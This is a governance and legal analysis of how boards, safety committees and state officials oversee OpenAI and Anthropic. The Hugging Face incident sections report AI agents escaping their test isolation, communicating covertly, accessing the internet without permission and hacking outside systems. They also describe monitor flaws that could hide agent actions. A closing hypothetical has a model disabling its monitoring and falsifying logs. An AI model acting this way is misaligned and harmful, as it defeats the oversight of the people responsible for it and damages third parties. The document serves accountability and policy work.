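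In its update on the August measures, OpenAI wrote that "we" had determined that Astra might have Critical capabilities and that "we" required the strictest security for work on it. The wording doesn't show whether the chief executive, the safety staff or the directors made the decision. OpenAI did say that the SSC would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face incident, but that is different from ordering a pause.

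OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done, said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that is more careful about its limits may also give up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to give up than earlier models. This is a manager's technical explanation, and the article mentions no director or committee.

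The simplest reading is that management made all three decisions. But the SSC may have privately requested one of them, or managers may have held GPT-6.1 Astra back because they expected the committee to object. A committee with a credible veto would often influence managers through such expectations, leaving almost no public trace, but the public record would look the same if the SSC had played no part. Christiano's appointment less than three weeks before the GPT-6.1 Astra decision is at most weak evidence of the committee's influence, since OpenAI was already under heavy pressure after the summer's incidents.

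These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up revenue for safety. They are much weaker evidence of control by the board, because managers who chose to pause could also choose to resume. OpenAI could resolve most of the uncertainty by reporting, for each decision, whether the SSC was told beforehand, whether it voted, and whose approval was needed to restart.

### Training and internal use

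Halting a release protects the public from harm caused by customers who misuse a model, or by a model that behaves badly when customers use it. It doesn't prevent harm the model causes while it is still inside the company. The Hugging Face attack came from models that were being tested, so a veto over their release would not have prevented it.

The California agreement is less clear about these earlier stages. The SSC's oversight covers "model development and deployment", and its approval right extends to the company's safety and security actions "as described above". On a natural reading, starting a risky training run could require approval. But paragraph 11 names halting a release as the most severe measure and does not mention halting a training run. OpenAI could argue that halting a release is therefore the limit of the committee's power. The SSC could answer that the phrase "up to and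 including" does not rule out a different kind of mitigation, such as pausing training. The SSC's reading seems better, given the reference to development, but the unpublished contract may define the power more narrowly.

Even if the committee has the legal power to stop a model, timing is a practical difficulty. A release has a date, so managers know when to bring it to the directors. Training lasts for months and involves many smaller choices about tools, test environments and monitoring, none of which looks like a decision for a board. Not For Private Gain cites a report in The Information that OpenAI built Astra with a technique that makes it cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. If that unconfirmed report is accurate, the important safety decision came long before the release review. At that review, the directors could only accept the finished model, demand safeguards around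 it or reject it.

Rejecting a model is also harder by then, because the company has already paid for the training, and customers and investors may be expecting the model. The same directors might find it much easier to refuse an experimental technique at the start, when refusing would slow the project slightly rather than waste the money spent on training.

OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its public release. Even when the SSC keeps a model from the public, employees can go on using it for research, and someone could steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A committee that halts a release should therefore also decide who inside the company may use the model, and with what internet access.

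Part-time directors can't approve every test, but they could require their approval at a few points, such as before a highly capable model first gets access to real networks. Staff could stop work on their own after a serious incident but would need the committee's permission to resume. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations within three days of a crash caused by its models. Under such a rule, the decision to resume would have gone to people who were not trying to finish the evaluations.

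### Anthropic's committee and its scaling policy

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elected both, so neither needed the founders' votes to get his seat. Because the committee has two members, it can act by vote only if both agree.

KSL's account of the share prospectus does not describe the committee's powers. Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee, so Anthropic's board could authorize these two directors to stop a model. The board could later withdraw that authority. OpenAI's Foundation has somewhat less freedom to weaken the SSC, because it must notify California first.

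Anthropic's main safety document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), first adopted in September 2023. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. The policy once relied mainly on AI Safety Levels, a set of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. The current version covers these levels in an appendix and centers on a roadmap for safety work and a series of risk reports, some of which outside experts review. Anthropic also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that after the February 2026 rewrite, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

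That change affects the board as well as management. A director who wants to stop a model can argue that the company has broken a fixed rule. A risk report gives the director evidence but leaves more room to disagree about what to do. But the newer approach can deal with dangers that nobody anticipated when writing the thresholds. OpenAI had that difficulty with Astra, when its framework called for safeguards that it had not yet defined.

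Anthropic has given different accounts of its board's role in releasing models. In 2024 it described the board, supported by the trust, as its third line of defense and as ultimately responsible for signing off on high-stakes decisions such as deploying a new frontier model. But under the version of the policy adopted that October, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a manager in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether to deploy. They had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, which gave the board a chance to object, but the release did not require a board vote.

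Critics objected in 2024 that the board was hardly an independent check, since its four members included two executives and an investor. The trust's appointees now hold four of seven seats, which addresses much of that complaint. But Dario Amodei is still both a director and the executive responsible for the models, so he would be reviewing his own decision if a release came to the full board.

Anthropic's board governs the company, so it has the legal power to stop any release by majority vote. NDTV Profit reports that the prospectus warns investors that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose. That warning would give the board some protection if investors complained. The trust has power over directors but cannot itself stop a model. Neither the trust nor the safety and risk committee is known to have a published right to veto a release,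 whereas OpenAI's SSC has one under the agreements with the two states.

The difference matters most when time is short. If Kolter learned on a Friday that OpenAI planned to release a dangerous model on Monday, he could call a meeting of the SSC and ask two other members to vote for a halt. In the same situation, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade a majority of the company's directors to stop the model, or find and elect replacements who would, by Monday.

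## Keeping the board informed between releases

Kolter could halt a release only if somebody told him about the danger beforehand. Training runs and internal tests have no release date to prompt a review, so directors learn about problems during training or internal testing only if a rule requires someone to report them or an employee decides to.

### The duty to monitor

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to stay informed. The rule comes from a 1996 Court of Chancery decision about Caremark, a health-care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors break the rule if they fail to set up any system for reporting serious problems to the board, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it.

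Directors are liable for either failure only if they acted in bad faith. That counts as disloyalty, so a charter clause that excuses them from paying damages for carelessness does not protect them. But bad faith is hard to prove, and the judge in the Caremark case thought such a claim might be the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims more realistic. A stockholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after listeria in its ice cream killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food-safety committee and did not require managers to tell it about them. The company answered that it had followed government food-safety rules and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety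 was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors had apparently made no effort of their own to monitor it.

In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and managers told the directors about it only when they chose to. After the first crash, in October 2018, the directors did not hold a call about it for 25 days, and attendance was optional. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. Neither case went to trial, and both courts assumed that the allegations in the complaints were true, as judges do at that stage.

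Dangerous models are as central a risk to an AI developer as contamination is to an ice-cream maker. Courts usually apply the duty of oversight to legal risks rather than ordinary business risks, but a model that breaks into another company's computers creates both kinds.

OpenAI's directors would still be hard to sue under this rule, because OpenAI has a committee responsible for safety, which Blue Bell and Boeing did not have. A plaintiff would probably have to show that warnings reached the directors and that they knowingly ignored them. If managers never passed the warnings on, that claim would fail. The rule therefore works much better against a board with no reporting system than against a board with a poor one.

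### What a reporting system needs

Blue Bell's managers had the test results and decided what the board would see. Fixed reporting triggers would take that decision away from them. An AI company could require a report whenever a model reaches a network it was not supposed to, obtains a password nobody gave it, or runs without the usual monitoring. An engineer can check whether any of these has happened. If the rule only requires reports of "serious" incidents, the people who may have caused an incident still decide whether it is serious enough to report.

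The reports also need deadlines. A company might allow 24 hours if a model has taken control of an internal system or harmed an outsider, and 72 hours for less serious events. The first report could be one paragraph, because it is meant to let directors ask questions before staff resume the work.

Employees need a way to reach the directors without going through management. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 federal law passed after accounting scandals, offers a good model. It requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to have a procedure for confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. The committee can also hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and the outside auditor reports directly to it. A safety committee could have the same rights on safety matters. Senior managers also have a legal reason to cooperate, because the Court of Chancery held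 in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers must report warning signs upward.

Good minutes would record what the directors heard, what they asked and what they decided. In *Marchand*, the minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, and the court inferred that there had been none. Good minutes would also show whether a committee had asked for a delay or management had offered one. Outsiders can't tell which happened with OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

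Finally, the board needs its own staff to read the reports. Part-time directors can decide what to do about ten incidents, but they can't search hundreds of engineering alerts for the ten that matter.

### The committee's rights to information and staff

Paragraph 10 of the California Attorney General's agreement entitles Kolter to attend the company's board meetings and see what its directors regularly receive, along with anything else the company tells them about AI safety and security. But it does not entitle him to information that managers don't give the board, such as news of a failed test.

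In September 2024 OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release. This reporting works best for models that OpenAI plans to release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a release review would not have brought it to the committee. A report on "future models" might have included it, depending on how OpenAI interprets that phrase.

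Under paragraph 13, the company must give the Foundation, without charge, the staff, research, models and tools that the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission. It must do so under a contract that it cannot end without the Foundation's written consent. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could use this right to ask for a full-time team and direct access to the company's incident records.

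The right has two weaknesses. Employees on loan from the company would still depend on it for their careers, and nine of the 11 Foundation directors who would settle a dispute also sit on the company's board. The Foundation could avoid the first problem by hiring its own people, which it can easily afford with a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $200 billion.

In September 2026, the Not For Private Gain coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had announced several hires for grantmaking and operations, including its first full-time hires in March, but still had no chief executive. The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13.

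That rating may count against the wrong organization. The company breaks paragraph 13 if it fails to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the Foundation has requested. If the SSC never asked for staff, the failure is mostly the Foundation's. The lack of an announcement is also fairly weak evidence, since a charity has more reason to publicize the people who give out its grants than to publicize a committee's analysts.

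Bret Taylor testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and indicated that it had no staff dedicated to AI safety research, which gives the coalition's concern more weight. An oversight committee needs a few people who can read an incident report and question the engineers who wrote it, even if it has no research laboratory of its own. If the Foundation has no such people, the directors must rely on employees of the company they oversee or do the analysis themselves. Kolter and Christiano have the expertise to do it, but both also have other jobs.

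### The Hugging Face incident

During cybersecurity evaluations in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the controls meant to isolate them, communicated without permission, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI, Hugging Face and others. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it on August 26.

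| Date in 2026 | Event | Who is known to have known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12 | An agent left its first message for other agents | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent communicating without permission and instances of forbidden internet access | That team |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to a cyber evaluation, which on-call staff allowed to continue | On-call staff and responders |
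| July 4–5 | Agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI opened a security incident | Incident leaders, who did not know about the agents' improvised message board |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | Unknown above the incident team |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as is known |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own agents |
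| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation and identify its agents as the likely attackers | Responders, who reported to executives |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role and mentioned briefings of the SSC | The public and, by OpenAI's account, the SSC |
| July 28 | OpenAI promised to go over the completed review with the SSC and its internal Safety Advisory Group | The public |
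| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside research groups published their findings | The public |

The earliest known reference to the SSC is in the July 21 post, where OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls and their impact. OpenAI has since edited the post, so this date is not quite certain. On July 24 a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. OpenAI (2026) also said this in another version of its July post.

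OpenAI has not disclosed when it first told the committee about the incident. For some days, the technical report covers the agents' activity almost hour by hour, but it has no entry for a report to a director. It mentions the SSC only at the end, in a general description of OpenAI's safety governance. The directors may have heard about the May or June events privately. If they first heard around July 21, that was eight weeks after an internal team saw the first signs and more than three weeks after the alert described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

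The information seems to have stopped well below the board. Responders knew about the agents' message board on June 27, but the leaders who handled the server crash eight days later did not. A promise that executives will brief the SSC would not have helped if nobody had told the executives. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so some staff apparently saw a pattern that the people handling the crash did not consider.

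Fixed reporting triggers would probably have made a difference. Suppose OpenAI had required a report to the SSC within 72 hours whenever a model reached the internet without permission. If the team recognized the breach on May 26, when the agents first reached the internet, the committee would have known by May 29, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had required a report within 24 hours whenever a model took control of an internal system, the committee would have received one by July 6, the day before OpenAI resumed the evaluations.

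The directors might still have accepted an assurance that everything was under control. Security staff had looked at the June 27 alert and decided that the evaluation could continue, and a committee of part-time directors would need a good reason to overrule them. But the directors could have asked whether the alert was connected to what another team had seen in May, and who would approve restarting the evaluations.

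Directors would need staff to handle the number of reports. When California sued OpenAI over the incident in November, the state's attorney general said in a statement that there had been 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Directors who read each report separately could easily miss connections between them, so staff would need to keep one list of all incidents and look for patterns.

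A regular report on what OpenAI was not monitoring might have been even more useful. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It ran the software on many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these evaluations, which tested a model's hacking ability. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Directors can ask why the company left these tests unmonitored without understanding how the software works.

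### OpenAI's new escalation rules

After the incident, OpenAI began writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement on June 27, when staff could leave an evaluation running without having explained the agents' behavior.

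As OpenAI described them in August, the rules cover security, safety and alignment staff but don't require anyone to tell the SSC. OpenAI could require a notice to the committee whenever responders use the 30-minute rule to pause a run.

OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings when it published the report, so it may have changed the rules since. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published findings that day. They had studied how the agents behaved, so their findings don't establish what the directors knew.

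### Embedded assessors

Outside researchers can tell a board things that employees have missed or would rather not report. In a pilot review from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each had one researcher inside OpenAI. The researchers found several flaws in the company's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

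In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations for a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements, and Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Who receives the findings | Known limits |
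| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI, and the public through two reports | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI; terms for the public unclear | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI, and the public in part | No public results about internal-only models |
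| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication | Terms for redaction unclear |

The terms Mowshowitz quotes don't require assessors to report to the SSC or to either board. They mostly restrict what assessors may tell the public, and they wouldn't stop OpenAI from giving directors the full text. The 61-page report shows that OpenAI can receive an unedited version even when the public doesn't. The Foundation could also argue that it reasonably requires these reports under paragraph 13. So the SSC can probably get the unedited findings if it asks, but there is no public evidence that it receives them automatically or has asked.

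Apollo's terms do the most to protect its independence. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. It is unclear whether an assessor could take an employee's unconfirmed warning directly to Kolter, though a board would want to hear such warnings.

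An unedited report can still be incomplete if the assessor saw too little. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

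Recent dismissals make the approved list more important. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Justified or not, the firings could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors. A confidential channel to the SSC would let those employees raise concerns without taking them outside OpenAI.

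The assessors also won't examine what the directors most needed to know in July. METR had asked to analyze OpenAI's internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as its example, but the agreed work covers one training run. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may find a dangerous model that OpenAI has missed, but the SSC would need another source to learn whether staff were following the rules for reporting a dangerous model.

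### The auditor in the White House accord

An auditor could check whether staff follow those rules. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement under which each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro reports that OpenAI has linked its embedded assessors to the accord, which OpenAI describes as an agreement "to independent assessments of our safety controls".

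The four assessors are a poor substitute for an auditor because they mainly study models. An auditor could sample security alerts and check whether staff had escalated each one on time. At OpenAI, that might have revealed that the team that saw the first signs in May and the leaders who handled the crash in July had different information.

It isn't clear whether the auditors will report to the board committees or to management, or whether a committee will receive an auditor's draft before managers can edit it. Because the accord is not legally enforceable, much depends on the contracts each company signs. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley model, the committee would hire the auditor, set its fee and meet with it without managers present.

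OpenAI also has to decide which committee to use. The SSC is the obvious choice, but it belongs to the Foundation, and the accord might call for a committee of the company's own board. Kolter and Christiano could not vote on that committee because neither is a director of the company. Paragraph 10 would let Kolter attend its meetings, and he could reasonably claim a copy of any safety audit it received, but Christiano has no such right. The auditor could avoid the problem by sending the same report to both committees on the same day.

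Anthropic would have less difficulty because its safety and risk committee is already part of the company's board. As a listed company, Anthropic must also give its audit committee the Sarbanes-Oxley powers, but these cover accounting. The board would have to choose to give the safety committee similar rights to hear from employees and hire its own experts. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could also ask for the auditor's report, since they would need the same information to judge whether to replace a director.

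## Reporting to attorneys general and other state officials

State officials depend on OpenAI for information even more than its directors do, because they have no seat in its meetings and no staff inside the company. Under the restructuring agreements of October 2025, OpenAI must report to the attorneys general of California and Delaware because a charity controls it. State AI laws separately require reports from any sufficiently large developer, whatever its legal form, and most of those reports go to other offices.

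### What OpenAI owes under the restructuring agreements

The table follows the California Attorney General's agreement and covers everything that OpenAI must report to people outside it.

| Who reports | To whom | On what | When | Must it be public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Group PBC | The public | Progress toward the mission | At least once a year | Yes |
| Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee | Attorney general | An agenda set beforehand | Available to meet twice a year | No |
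| Senior members of the company | Attorney general | An agenda set beforehand | Available to meet quarterly, and more often as needed | No |
| OpenAI | Attorney general | Its operations and progress toward the mission | In time for those meetings | No |
| OpenAI | Attorney general | The contract giving the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right, and any material amendment | Promptly | No |
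| OpenAI Foundation | Attorney general | Material changes to the SSC's authority | In advance, with no minimum period | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Attorney general | Four kinds of change to the company | At least 21 days before consenting | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Attorney general | Further information about one of those four changes | Promptly, on request | No |

Delaware's terms are similar. Not For Private Gain compared the two states' documents paragraph by paragraph and found Delaware counterparts for the annual report, the meetings, the 21-day notice and the right to hire experts. The only difference it noted in the notice rules is that only California gets notice before OpenAI moves a headquarters out of the state.

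In a press release, the Delaware Department of Justice described its right more loosely, as "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance". A press release is not a reliable source for the exact terms, but that phrase would cover some changes that California's list leaves out.

### Meetings that the state has to ask for

Under paragraph 18 of the California agreement, members of the Mission and Strategy Committee "will be available to meet" with the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior members of the company will be available every quarter. This allows the state up to six meetings a year, but OpenAI keeps its promise even if the state never asks for one. Not For Private Gain presumes that OpenAI has complied, but found no public information about how often the meetings take place or what they cover.

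The state can't insist on meeting the people who know most about safety. The agreement doesn't require Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, or any other committee member to attend. It also doesn't define "senior members" of the company, so OpenAI could send its head of safety systems or a lawyer.

The more useful part of paragraph 18 requires OpenAI to work with the office beforehand to set an agenda, and to provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". An official could use the agenda to ask about every escape from a test environment since the last meeting, and would have a strong claim to an answer. If the official left the agenda to OpenAI, the meeting might mostly cover grants and hiring.

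### Changes to the safety committee's authority

The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period, so a letter sent the evening before a change would arguably comply.

The SSC's powers come partly from a resolution of the Foundation's board and partly from the Foundation's contract with the company, and the two have different notice rules. The board would have to notify California before narrowing the resolution, but the Foundation and the company would only have to send a copy of a contract amendment "promptly" afterward. California could argue that an amendment weakening the approval right also changes the committee's authority and therefore requires advance notice. That seems the better reading, but the agreement should have made it explicit.

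### Four changes that require 21 days' notice

The longer notice applies before the Foundation consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission as set out in its Delaware charter
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or materially reduces the rights of its Class N stock in another way
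- a move of either headquarters out of California.

This list does not clearly cover repeal of the mission-only rule, which governs what directors consider on safety issues. OpenAI could delete the rule without changing the sentence that states the mission. Doing so quietly would still be reckless, because paragraph 8 of the agreement describes the rule as part of the charter, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. But a state that wanted three weeks' notice of the repeal should have included it in the list.

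The notice gives the attorney general's office time to ask questions, and to go to court if it has grounds, but it doesn't give the office a veto.

The notice period starts when the office receives a complete notice during business hours. A notice that arrives after 5:00 p.m., or on a weekend or holiday, counts as filed on the next business day. The table shows three cases.

| What the Foundation does | Notice counts as filed | Earliest date for consent |
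| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivers a complete notice at 4:30 p.m. on Friday, December 4, 2026 | Friday, December 4 | Friday, December 25 |
| Delivers a complete notice at 5:30 p.m. on Friday, December 4, 2026 | Monday, December 7 | Monday, December 28 |
| Delivers an incomplete notice on December 4 and the missing facts at noon on Monday, December 21 | Monday, December 21 | Monday, January 11, 2027 |

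In the second case, the Foundation loses three days because of an hour's delay. But the state gains little, because the 21 days include weekends and Christmas, leaving its staff 14 working days.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review of the original restructuring on October 9, 2024, and finished it more than a year later. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final deal on October 10 and 13, 2025, and they reached an agreement on October 27. This was possible because the states had already been negotiating with OpenAI for months. Three weeks is probably enough time to review a transaction the state has been following and far too little for one it didn't expect, so the state has a good reason to use its quarterly meetings.

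The rule on incomplete notices protects the state more than the 21-day period does. A notice must include all the material facts the attorney general needs to evaluate the change, and the 21 days don't start until it does. The agreement doesn't settle who decides whether a notice is complete, or how soon the office must object if it isn't, so the Foundation would be wise to get written confirmation that its notice is complete before relying on a date. Once a notice is complete, nothing in the agreement pauses the 21 days while OpenAI answers requests for more detail.

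No change requiring this notice was known to have occurred by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

### Experts at the Foundation's expense

California can hire experts or consultants to help it review these changes at the Foundation's expense. The attorney general chooses them at his sole discretion and can put them under contract in advance, which matters because the state has only 14 working days for its review. The Foundation covers the state's actual, reasonable and direct costs, including administrative costs, but the state must limit them to what the review needs and try not to duplicate work.

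The charity pays for reviews, so in principle they leave less money for grants, but the Foundation is rich enough that the effect would be very small.

The right covers only transactions that require the 21-day notice. If California wanted a specialist to examine how OpenAI tests its models, or whether the SSC had enough information to approve a release, paragraph 20 would not make the Foundation pay, though the state could still hire someone with its own money. Outside expertise would probably help most with these technical questions, since a state's lawyers already know how to analyze a change of control.

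### No express duty to report a safety incident

The California agreement does not expressly require OpenAI to tell the attorney general about a safety incident. It requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice before moving its headquarters to Nevada, but sets no deadline for telling the state that a model has broken into another company's computers.

The state could argue that paragraph 18 covers incidents anyway, because a serious loss of control affects both OpenAI's operations and its progress toward a mission that, in Delaware's description, includes developing AI safely. That argument is reasonable, but the duty to provide timely information is tied to scheduled meetings, and OpenAI could say that the next meeting was soon enough. The state's non-objection also depended on no material change requiring OpenAI to update what it had told the state. That condition is a weak basis for a continuing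 duty to report because it probably concerned only the period before the restructuring closed.

California's attorney general may instead hear from an employee. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a developer may not prevent staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, or punish them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. This route doesn't depend on management, but it requires an employee willing to risk their career.

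A short clause would have closed most of the gap by committing OpenAI to send both attorneys general a copy of any incident report when it files the report with any government.

### Three state laws that apply to any large developer

SB 53 is one of three state laws that require incident reports from developers of the most advanced AI models. A "frontier developer" under SB 53 is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic both qualify easily, and the test doesn't depend on whether a developer is a charity or a public benefit corporation.

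A March 2026 amendment brought New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closer to California's law but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

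| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
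| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Regular confidential reports | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
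| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the New York penalties in December 2025. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois figures. Neither law lets private citizens sue over a missed report, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* explain.

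The fines are small for companies of this size. The hypothetical model in the earlier example earned $500 million in profit a month, or $1 million about every hour and a half. A developer that hid several incidents could face several fines, but it would probably worry more about the bad publicity.

What counts as a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

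A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports the same definition in New York's law, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same thresholds. Stealing the weights of OpenAI's best model would not by itself be a critical safety incident under SB 53 if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face is a less clear case, because it would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much danger that revealed.

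Officials may therefore learn more from the regular summaries of risks from internal use than from the incident reports. The summaries cover unreleased models, including research prototypes. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that does few assessments will have little to report. Developers can also propose their own reporting schedule, if it is reasonable.

Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. It must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes. Illinois also requires disclosure statements.

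### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its published safety framework. According to Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the results to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Carahsoft sells technology to governments, and its account is less authoritative than the statute.

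Unlike OpenAI's embedded assessors, the auditor will check whether the company follows its own framework, so the audit will be only as demanding as that framework. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework lacks the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches its Critical threshold. If OpenAI uses the newer framework in Illinois, it could break that promise and still pass the audit. If the SSC wanted a stricter audit, it could ask the auditor to test compliance with both frameworks.

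### One incident under all the rules

Suppose that at 9:00 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, OpenAI's engineers discover that a model used for internal research has switched off part of its monitoring and falsified the logs to hide this. The model also spent the weekend probing an electricity company's network. Nobody has been hurt. OpenAI decides that morning that this is a critical safety incident. Suppose also that the incident meets all three states' definitions.

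| Recipient | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | 9:00 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 9:00 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 16 |
| California's and Delaware's attorneys general, as supervisors of the charity | No express deadline |
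| The SSC | No deadline in these laws |

A shorter deadline applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California and Illinois both give the developer 24 hours to warn an appropriate law enforcement or public safety authority. If OpenAI's engineers learned at 2:00 p.m. on Monday that the model could cut power to a hospital at any moment, the company would have until 2:00 p.m. on Tuesday to give that warning.

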